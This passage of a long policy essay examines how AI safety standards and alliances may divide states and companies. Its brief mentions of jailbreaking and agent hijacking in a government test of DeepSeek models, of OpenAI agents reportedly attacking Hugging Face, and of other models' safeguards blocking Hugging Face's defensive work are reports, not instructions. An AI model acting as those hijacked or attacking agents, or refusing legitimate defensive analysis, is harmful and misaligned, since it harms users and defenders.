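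Other outsiders faced the same tests as China but did not found rival organisations, which is a further reason to doubt that moral condemnation was decisive. Indonesia, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan joined one that China had already designed and promised to host. China differed from them in its size and its quarrel with the United States. But a single country's case can't settle the question, and China might have been content with CnAISDA and a seat in the institute network if the network had offered it one in 2025.

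How hostile WAICO will be is also uncertain. It could become an example of what the political scientists Morse and Keohane call "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones. But Guey and colleagues, who borrow the term, think WAICO is more likely to be a place where developing countries agree on a common position to take to larger forums. The United Nations held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, and the WAICO agreement treats the UN as the central venue. If WAICO works mainly as a caucus inside the UN, it would compete with the United States for votes without setting up a separate system of rules.

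### Pressure to choose

In August 2026 the State Department had a draft letter that would have made the division much firmer. According to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, it warned the 35 countries that had signed the June statement on AI policy against joining "duplicative initiatives" and included the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft named neither China nor WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August.

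The department has since said much the same in public. The Korea Times reports that it told reporters a country could not be a "trusted partner" while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence". "Substantively" is vague enough that the department could count signing the WAICO agreement, or wait to see whether a country sends officials and money.

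Kazakhstan has gone furthest in refusing to choose between the United States and China. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he attended the ceremony in Shanghai that made Kazakhstan a founding member of WAICO. The country has minerals that AI hardware needs and cheap electricity for data centres. Its government signed an investment deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion, while Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told a newspaper, "We don't want this binary choice", and called the country's position precarious.

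Joining both groups has so far committed Kazakhstan to little, because Pax Silica's declaration is non-binding and WAICO has barely begun work. Kazakhstan was not among the ten states that signed the San Francisco Declaration. Pax Silica's inner circle may have closed to states that belong to both groups, but Kazakhstan's absence may also mean very little, since most other Pax Silica members hadn't signed by then either.

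Singapore's government says it is considering joining WAICO, although the country helped found Pax Silica, belongs to the institute network and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Indonesia has already joined WAICO, but Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said the country should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system". Neither government describes its decision as a judgement about who develops AI responsibly.

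Some states also mix American and Chinese technology without joining a new group. The Saudi company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese company's open model, and Saudi Arabia is buying advanced chips from Nvidia. The Japanese professor Takahiro Tsuchiya expects Japan, a close American ally, to keep using cheaper Chinese models where the risk is low.

An ultimatum would change these calculations. Suppose membership of Pax Silica is worth 6 to a state, because it brings chips and investment, and membership of WAICO is worth 2. Without an ultimatum, the state joins both and gains 8. If the United States expels members that also belong to WAICO, this state leaves WAICO and keeps 6. A poorer state might value Pax Silica at 2 and WAICO at 5, and would leave Pax Silica instead. The rule would divide countries by whose help they need more, regardless of their safety records.

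China could then raise its offer until the first state changed its mind, and the United States could respond. Such a contest would turn two overlapping groups into the rival blocs that the letter presumably treated as already real. A state could escape the ozone treaty's trade restrictions by proving that it complied, but Pax Silica's declaration doesn't define what makes a partner trusted, and the only condition American officials have spelled out is staying away from the other side.

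They may not enforce it. Expelling Kazakhstan would deprive the group of a mineral supplier, and losing Singapore would be worse. If Singapore joins WAICO and the United States does nothing, other members will reasonably conclude that they can join too.

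## Whether safety standards divide AI companies

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. The promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

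A competitor that expects this kind of help can be more careful. Suppose, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, that a competitor leads OpenAI by 0.2 and each company finds the other's victory as bad as a disaster. Without the promise, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The promise gives the leader the option of taking every precaution and hoping that OpenAI steps aside. The leader gets 1 if OpenAI steps aside and it wins safely, and 0 if OpenAI refuses and overtakes it. Racing is worth 0.2, so the leader should be careful if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that OpenAI will step aside. Armstrong and colleagues didn't study promises like this, and a real leader might go back to taking fewer precautions as soon as OpenAI refused.

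The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a project is value-aligned and safety-conscious. If OpenAI decides, it has a strong commercial reason to judge that a competitor's project doesn't qualify. OpenAI's staff may also become more eager to beat a project that fails the test, because they now have an official reason to think it dangerous. The promise could therefore reduce rivalry among developers that trust one another and increase it with everyone else.

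Developers that both talk a great deal about safety may still not trust each other much. PPC Land's *Sam Altman calls Anthropic's Super Bowl ads dishonest in live interview* describes a quarrel, unrelated to safety, between OpenAI's chief executive and Anthropic over advertising in chatbots.

It's unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the promise. *Planning for AGI and beyond* repeated it in 2023 as a commitment to assist other organisations instead of racing them. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for the company that leave the promise out. Altman expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in June 2026, but OpenAI's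 policy agenda that month named the five principles as its guide (OpenAI, 2026).

The trigger has also become harder to apply. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought "we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. If he is right, the time to step aside may already have passed.

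### Who belongs to what

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. They opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, so a careful company with weaker models doesn't qualify. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the four founders, Amazon and Meta as members. The members support independent research through a safety fund and exchange information under a voluntary agreement, but they have published few details about how the exchange works.

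Felstead's list of the Forum's members didn't include Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral or any Chinese developer. The list doesn't show whether any of them applied or whether the Forum turned anyone away.

The Forum has since helped its members act against outsiders. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using it to share information about distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can break the developer's terms of service. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* emphasises that distillation lets competitors build similar systems much more cheaply and undercut the original developers. The companies could also have had a safety reason, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards.

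Sherif's theory explains this without assuming any moral disagreement. Companies that compete for customers at home will cooperate when an outsider threatens every company's revenue. A refusal by the Forum's members to warn a Chinese developer about a dangerous flaw in its model would be better evidence for the moral view, since the warning wouldn't help the developer copy their models.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, had a broader membership. The signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks, to publish how they would stay within them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. All six of the Forum's later members signed, and so did xAI, Mistral, China's Zhipu AI and the Emirati company G42. But signing gave a company no access to the others' research, and it is easier to admit a competitor to an agreement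 that gives it nothing to use against the other members.

Other companies have organised around a different idea of safety. In July 2026, while the American government was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026).

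A few days later, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open-source security tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the 37 founding members (Raj, *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*). G42 joined almost at once, and its chief executive called open frontier models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

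The alliance could cite a recent case in which some developers' safeguards had hindered another company's defence. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, and ran it on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Nvidia said closed tools had been "unable to distinguish attackers from defenders".

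The alliance's members can present themselves as defenders of openness rather than as companies with weaker safeguards, as social identity theory would predict. But Nvidia also sells chips to people who run open models, and it said the world needs both closed and open ones. The alliance's founders may have cared more about their markets than about how others had judged them, and there is no sign that they excluded OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

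The table compares membership of these groups with the White House accord of September 2026.

| Company | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2025 | Open Secure AI Alliance, July 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | Yes | No | Yes, through SpaceX | Yes |
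| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No | No | No |

These companies do not divide into two camps. Microsoft belongs to both the Forum and Nvidia's alliance. Nvidia signed the accord alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, none of which was a founding member of Nvidia's alliance. Brewer would expect such crossing memberships to reduce hostility. Zhipu is the exception, because the only agreement it shares with the American companies is the oldest and least demanding one.

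### Decisions to keep someone out

Companies and governments have sometimes excluded others openly, which is much better evidence of exclusion than a missing name on a list. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever the customers operated. Anthropic said such owners' governments could force them to hand over data, and that its models could end up helping foreign militaries. An executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

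Anthropic thus accepted a substantial cost to keep some companies from using its models. This resembles out-group hostility, but a company that feared espionage and felt no hostility could also have made the same choice. The rule fits Amodei's case for a coalition of democracies better than it fits a safety standard, because it depends on ownership. For example, a Chinese-owned company in Singapore can't regain access by testing its own models carefully.

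OpenAI gave a different reason when it tried to cut off Cursor, a coding tool that Musk's SpaceX had bought. In August 2026 it said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, and proposed ending access in November. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies reached a new agreement in December, with stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs. Musk had been feuding with Altman for years and had sued OpenAI for $150 billion. If OpenAI's concern was sincere, a checkable promise about behaviour was enough to settle it despite the feud, but OpenAI may just have wanted a better contract.

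In another case, a government excluded a company that wouldn't drop its own standard. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. It wanted explicit bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that strike without human oversight. According to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman voices support for rival Anthropic's position on military AI safeguards*, Anthropic said the Pentagon had threatened to call it a "supply chain risk", a label never before applied to an American company. The Trump administration soon said it was applying the label.

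Altman had supported Anthropic's position earlier that week, but hours after Anthropic turned the Pentagon down, OpenAI made its own deal for classified military networks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). Some critics started a campaign to persuade ChatGPT users to switch to Anthropic's Claude. This looks like the anger at impurity that research on the black sheep effect would predict, since the two companies had seemed to agree, but it came from the public rather than from Anthropic.

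People at the competing companies mostly sided with Anthropic. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quotes Altman calling the government's dispute with Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". He also promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal. In March, 37 engineers, scientists and researchers at OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind asked to file a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026). They called the government's risk designation arbitrary and said it would harm public debate about AI's risks.

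OpenAI profited from its competitor's exclusion even though its chief executive and some of its staff objected to the exclusion. Agreement about military safeguards didn't stop OpenAI from taking the business. But the employees had little to gain personally from helping a competitor, so their brief is good evidence that people at competing companies can share moral views.

### Tests and rules that may favour insiders

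The details of how a government tests AI safety can affect whether the test excludes a company unfairly. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that found models from China's DeepSeek behind American models in performance, security and cost. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get past safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that hijacked their task.

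These large differences matter to anyone who gives such an agent access to email or a bank account. But the centre downloaded DeepSeek's open models and ran them on its own computers, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can add protections to the services through which they sell access. The differences may therefore reflect those protections as well as the models themselves. Running every model in the same way would be a fairer test of the developers' training, though a test for customers would need to examine the products people use.

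The evaluation also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. That may be a good reason to distrust a model on Chinese politics, but it is a different kind of problem from helping hackers. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. His remarks make it harder for a Chinese developer to treat the centre as a neutral examiner, though they don't make the measurements wrong. Even if DeepSeek had fixed the flaws, his warning about foreign AI would still have applied to it.

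This case documents criticism, but whether the criticism excluded anyone depends on how customers and regulators used it. In August 2026, the US government reviewed its framework for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others without publishing it. The secrecy is documented, but the harm from it is only alleged. Nolan reports critics' fear that Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Confirming this would require showing that the companies that reviewed the framework could prepare for the tests sooner, or got approval faster, than smaller developers with similar models. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI oversight in a civilian-led framework, objected mainly that people couldn't see and question rules hidden within the national security apparatus.

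AI companies and investors are also paying to influence who writes such rules. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that favours light national regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first named target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier developers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

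Here the two sides are fighting about a safety standard itself. They disagree about what the law should require of everybody, so it doesn't follow that either side wants to shut the other out. An investor with shares in many small AI companies may oppose a law because compliance is expensive, and Anthropic may gain if the law raises its rivals' costs. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation doesn't commit OpenAI to his view.

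### When competitors agree

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". It is the largest sign that concern about safety unites people across companies, though it did not bind their employers. People who work on safety are probably more likely to sign than their colleagues in sales, so the number of signatures doesn't show how a typical employee felt.

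After Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, two other chief executives, Musk and Altman, endorsed his call. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backs safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, though he says that pacing doesn't mean stopping innovation and warns against concentrating AI power among a few. These endorsements fit poorly with the moral view, because Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman had argued with Anthropic in public, yet both could support a competitor's proposal when they thought it was right or useful.

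Amodei's plan would involve Chinese developers only later and through their government, so the endorsements came from companies that American officials already regarded as being on their side. The same is true of the White House accord later that month, which six American companies signed and Microsoft and Amazon did not. Chinese developers weren't in a position to sign an agreement with the US president about American companies' internal controls, so their absence reflects the accord's limited reach more than a deliberate snub.

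The companies' next actions are more informative than their endorsements. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo planned to place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but could not request removals simply because a finding was unfavourable.

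The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that it fell short of the access an employee has. Apollo couldn't publish what it learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Competition between the companies had therefore increased outside scrutiny, but people could still disagree about who had kept the promise because there were two versions of it.

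OpenAI has also asked for standards that would bind its competitors. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, calls for common measurements and incident reports in complementary national and international standards, under American leadership. On 30 November, the company's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could change as safeguards improved. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower numbers for better models.

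A limit defined in this way could apply to developers in any country without anyone having to judge their virtue. But it would hold back only developers near the limit, while the others could catch up. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. Such standards would therefore serve both OpenAI's interests and its stated principles, so we can't tell from the proposal which of them motivated the company.

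### "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

Researchers who want responsible AI have divided among themselves without any company or government telling them to. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who also wanted to reduce harm from AI criticised the letter for paying too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to the damage AI companies were already doing.

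Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe the split between AI ethics and AI safety as a case of sorting, in which people with many different opinions come to see themselves as belonging to one of two camps. The "ethics" camp supposedly cares about present harms such as discrimination, and the "safety" camp about future systems that people can't control. Critics in the ethics camp have accused the safety camp of exaggerating what AI can do, taking money and attention away from people AI already hurts, and having roots in eugenics. Safety researchers have complained that their critics call them alarmists or compare them to a religion instead of answering their arguments.

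Some of the disagreement is about facts. Safety researchers tend to think that developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, whereas ethics researchers consider the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future. Ignoring the danger therefore looks reckless to the first group, and spending money on it looks self-indulgent to the second. Bristow and colleagues note that this difference affects whether people believe the other side is arguing in good faith. The factual dispute can therefore become a moral one even if neither side's values change.

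The camps also compete for funding and regulators' attention, so Sherif's theory applies as well. Some on the ethics side complain that companies have punished people for speaking up about present harms, while at least claiming to take extinction risk seriously. This complaint is more about jobs and influence than about which values are better.

Yet the two sides agree on a lot. Both worry about competitive pressure, support many of the same regulations, and think companies usually don't take responsibility seriously enough. Bristow and colleagues argue that there were never only two camps, and that people with mixed views help each side understand the other. There are fewer such people as more people sort into camps. The paper describes how researchers talk about one another and doesn't measure how many fit either stereotype, so the division may look deeper in public arguments than it is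 in most people's work.

This is the closest case in AI to what the moral view describes. The researchers share the aim of responsible AI, judge one another morally, and cooperate less than their common policies would suggest. But they had no shared safety standard that some had signed and others refused. A written standard might have helped by showing them how many particular rules they both supported.

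### What competition law allows

Companies that want to agree on safety may face problems under antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from conspiring against customers. Felstead examines four kinds of agreement that could cause legal trouble in the United States: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and sharing commercially sensitive information. A joint pause in development is the clearest example, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product that people want to buy. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with another project could raise a similar question, even if its purpose was good.

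Other kinds of cooperation are less likely to look like a conspiracy. Felstead describes companies testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 trial, and telling each other about accidents and near misses. They could also pool computing power for safety research, which would help smaller developers that can't afford enough of their own. The risk still depends on what information they share. Two companies could compare how they test for dangerous behaviour without revealing when they plan to release their next model or how much they will charge for it.

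The law may discourage agreements that a court would have allowed. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government to explain what kinds of safety coordination were permissible. Until that year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes new guidance projects at the American agencies and the abrupt departure of the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. These changes gave companies' lawyers reason to be cautious. It is hard to know how much cooperation this caution has prevented, because a company that never proposes an agreement leaves little evidence, and one that doesn't want to cooperate can use legal advice as an excuse.

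Felstead suggests legislation and official guidance to protect safety cooperation. He thinks such cooperation could reduce the hostility that makes an AI race more dangerous, and that companies that depend on each other's precautions would have more reason to keep to them. But antitrust law also protects companies outside a safety group. If the group's members agreed not to sell chips or computing power to a competitor, the competitor could ask a court to decide whether safety was the real reason. An exemption for every agreement labeled as a safety measure would remove that protection. A narrower exemption could cover joint testing and accident reports but not joint refusals to deal with a competitor, so that companies could cooperate on safety without being allowed to exclude competitors.

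## Designs meant to reduce exclusion and rivalry

A company shut out by its competitors can sue, but no court can make the United States and China deal fairly with each other. People who want states to agree on AI safety without making new enemies therefore have to build safeguards against exclusion and rivalry into the agreement itself. They propose different designs because some blame entry terms that outsiders can't meet, while others blame the race between the two strongest countries, the lack of a common purpose, or the danger that one government will mistake an accident for an attack.

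### Certifying countries by their conduct

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack, 2023) suggests an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify any country that regulates AI properly. A few founding states would set it up and agree on minimum standards. It would then check whether each country's rules meet those standards and whether the country enforces them. Because the IAIO would certify countries, not companies, a careful developer in a country with lax rules would still be excluded.

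Certified countries would refuse to import goods that contain AI from uncertified countries. They might also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs for making AI. The full report, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), extends the import ban to goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain. For example, a carmaker in a certified country that used driving software from an uncertified one couldn't sell its cars in other certified countries. The carmaker would look for another supplier, and the software company would have a reason to ask its own government for better regulation.

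An import ban could therefore put pressure on a state that makes its own chips, which Belfield's chip agreement could not. But the ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can find a chip in a car but can't tell which AI model helped design the gearbox, especially if the engineers ran a free model on their own computers.

Trager and colleagues would make the trade restrictions part of the standard to stop members from enforcing them loosely. A certified country that kept buying from uncertified ones could then lose its certificate, along with its access to every other member's market.

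This would create a problem for countries that trade with both sides. If China had no certificate, Kazakhstan could get one only by giving up Chinese AI products, however well it regulated its own developers. Anyone can meet the condition, and compliance can be checked, but meeting it includes shunning outsiders. Admitting countries based on their conduct could therefore divide them in much the same way as the State Department's demand that its partners stay out of competing initiatives.

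The evidence for certification comes from other fields. Trager and colleagues model the IAIO on the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Each listed country has committed to fix named weaknesses by agreed dates under FATF monitoring, according to the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025).

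Angola made this commitment in October 2024. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring 19 June 2026* (2026) reports that the country understands its risks better and lists what it still has to do, beginning with closer supervision of certain businesses outside ordinary banking. The list shows officials which tasks remain without morally condemning them. In the condition for joining a club, a published plan like this should raise *q*, the probability that compliance will end the restrictions.

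However, Angola was still on the list after 20 months, and its case doesn't show that listing reduces money laundering or resentment. A technical body also can't always keep politics out of its decisions. In 2023 the FATF suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine, not over the conduct of Russia's banks. Many governments thought the suspension was right, but Chinese officials deciding whether to trust an AI certifier could reasonably ask whether they might lose their certificate for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

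The proposal also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which Trager and colleagues think needs separate rules. Rivals probably fear that kind of AI most, and a government could protect a dangerous project from scrutiny by moving it into a defence ministry.

Poorer countries would need help to pay for regulators. Trager and colleagues want to spread the benefits of AI and give affected communities a voice, but their summary includes nothing as definite as the payments that helped bring India into the Montreal Protocol. WAICO avoids this difficulty by admitting any state without a test, but other countries then can't judge from membership how carefully a state regulates AI.

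### Starting with the rivals

Certification would probably begin among countries already on good terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead begin with the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published this draft agreement in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to control it.

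The draft limits how much computation developers can use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. By one estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Developers would need permission to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could train freely below that. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

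Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a secret project that stayed just within the limit on chips would need about 100 weeks to reach 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, a developer could get the same result with a ninth of the computation, in about 11 weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, and relies on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers as well as on counting chips.

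An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. When training needs permission, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve it in writing. Each government would also use its own satellites and spies, so neither would have to trust the other's word or an agency run by the other's allies.

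This design addresses the fear of coming second. Goldstein and Salib argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently behind, and this draft would require the United States to stop at the same limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the American lead, but they think the lead would provide little time, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

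They also estimate that a pact between the two countries would fail within a couple of years unless someone stopped the next country in line. Other countries would therefore have to obey an agreement that two governments control. If Brazil joined, for example, an American or Chinese inspector could refuse a Brazilian company permission to train a language model with 10²³ operations. Brazil would have no vote on the council and could attend its discussions only by invitation.

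Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. They might also impose sanctions on a state that worked towards superintelligence, or disrupt the work by other means. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build it. A government that trained a fairly ordinary model in defiance of the council would therefore be treated as a threat to humanity. In the experiment with American Democrats, people did more harm to opponents when those opponents could hurt them, so members who believed such a government was a threat might find it easy to support harsh measures against it.

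Scher and colleagues answer that the council reflects who has power over AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. It could admit other states later, but each new member would also have a veto, so expanding the council to make it fairer would make deadlock more likely. Even with two members, an emergency tightening of the limits would lapse after 30 days if either refused to confirm it.

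The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew a similar complaint from India. Under that treaty the nuclear powers kept their weapons, whereas here the United States and China would accept the same training limits as everyone else. Other countries might more readily accept rules made by two governments if those governments also have to follow them. India might still refuse, since it objected to its lower status under the treaty as well as to losing a weapon.

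No government has adopted the draft, and its authors admit that there is no political will for it. They cite many older arms treaties with similar provisions, but add that these prove only that states can agree to such provisions, not that the provisions work. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building and moving to a full halt in stages.

Even the early stages may be difficult. After meeting Xi in September 2026, Trump claimed the United States was leading China by at least a year, and he refused to slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). He also said unnamed others wanted to stop American progress because of that lead. If he meant it, he saw a slowdown as a rival's trick, and more careful drafting of an agreement wouldn't remove that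 suspicion.

### Technical work that rivals can share

Governments that won't limit their own developers may still work together on selected problems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, tries to identify work that a government could safely share with a rival. It considers four risks of joint research, which might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful.

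These dangers exist even in safety research. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique but also made models more useful. Cooperation in general has also moved skills between countries. Microsoft opened a laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 the laboratory's researchers published an advance in neural network design that developers everywhere adopted. One of the laboratory's early leaders later founded a Chinese AI company.

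Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of work and judged two of them easier to share:

| Area | What rivals would do together | Main difficulty | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check claims about models, chips and data centres | Inspectors may see secrets, or a partner may build in a way to cheat | Easier |
| Protocols | Write down agreed procedures and definitions | Governments may push rules that favour themselves | Easier |
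| Infrastructure | Share computers or software for safety research | Either side could use them for other purposes | Harder |
| Evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | Tests for weapons may contain national security secrets | Harder |

Verification is easier because it can mean checking a claim both sides already know about. An inspector who asks what data a developer used to train a model may get a valuable answer, but learns much less if the developer openly discloses the data and the inspector only confirms that the model came from it. The Open Skies Treaty applied a similar idea to military aircraft. It let countries fly over each other's territory but fixed the resolution of their cameras in advance, so each side knew how much the other could see.

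One of the partners could still design a checking system with a hidden flaw, then use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find mistakes. That should help with software, but letting outsiders examine every chip is harder.

Written protocols reveal little because they mostly record what everybody knows. They can cover thresholds for unacceptable risk, ways to protect a model from theft, and a common definition of an AI incident. Governments can choose how much detail to give and leave out anything related to weapons.

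This approach is meant to reduce the suspicion that any cooperation helps the enemy. It doesn't require countries to agree on democracy, or even to like each other much. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure nuclear explosions, which helped with later arms control. In the early 1960s, the Americans also described to the Soviets the basic design of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too.

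Those exchanges did not end the Cold War, and one shouldn't expect more from similar exchanges on AI. American and Chinese researchers already work together often. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and it stayed ahead through 2022. This collaboration did not prevent export controls or hostile speeches. Joint work may preserve some knowledge and personal contacts during a dispute without doing much to settle it.

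The ranking of the four areas is also a judgement by its authors, who assessed the risks and left the size of the benefits for later research. The safest topics to share could be the least useful, because a protocol that records only common knowledge won't help anyone control a poorly understood model.

China may also be absent from the network of government testing institutes for a practical reason. The network concentrates on evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the harder things for rivals to share. Its members' caution about testing models with China could have kept China out even if they had never mentioned values. A separate group working only on verification or definitions might admit Chinese experts more easily.

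### Writing the rules together

The designs so far try to make agreement possible between groups that remain rivals, but some psychologists have tried to change the groups themselves. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys aged about eleven to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma. They divided the boys into two groups and had them compete for prizes in a tournament. Within days, the groups were insulting each other, burning flags and raiding cabins.

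Bringing the boys together for meals and films did not reduce the rivalry between the groups, and they threw food at each other during the meals. The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that wouldn't start. The boys went back to quarrelling after the first problem, but after several they had begun to make friends with members of the other group.

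Sherif concluded that groups become friendlier when they share a goal that neither can reach alone. Preventing an AI accident that could harm both the United States and China might be such a goal. But the boys in Sherif's Robbers Cave experiment had finished their tournament before they had to pull the truck together, whereas American and Chinese developers would have to cooperate while still competing for customers and military advantage. The boys' quarrel was also only a couple of weeks old, and Brewer thinks common goals can backfire between groups that distrust each other.

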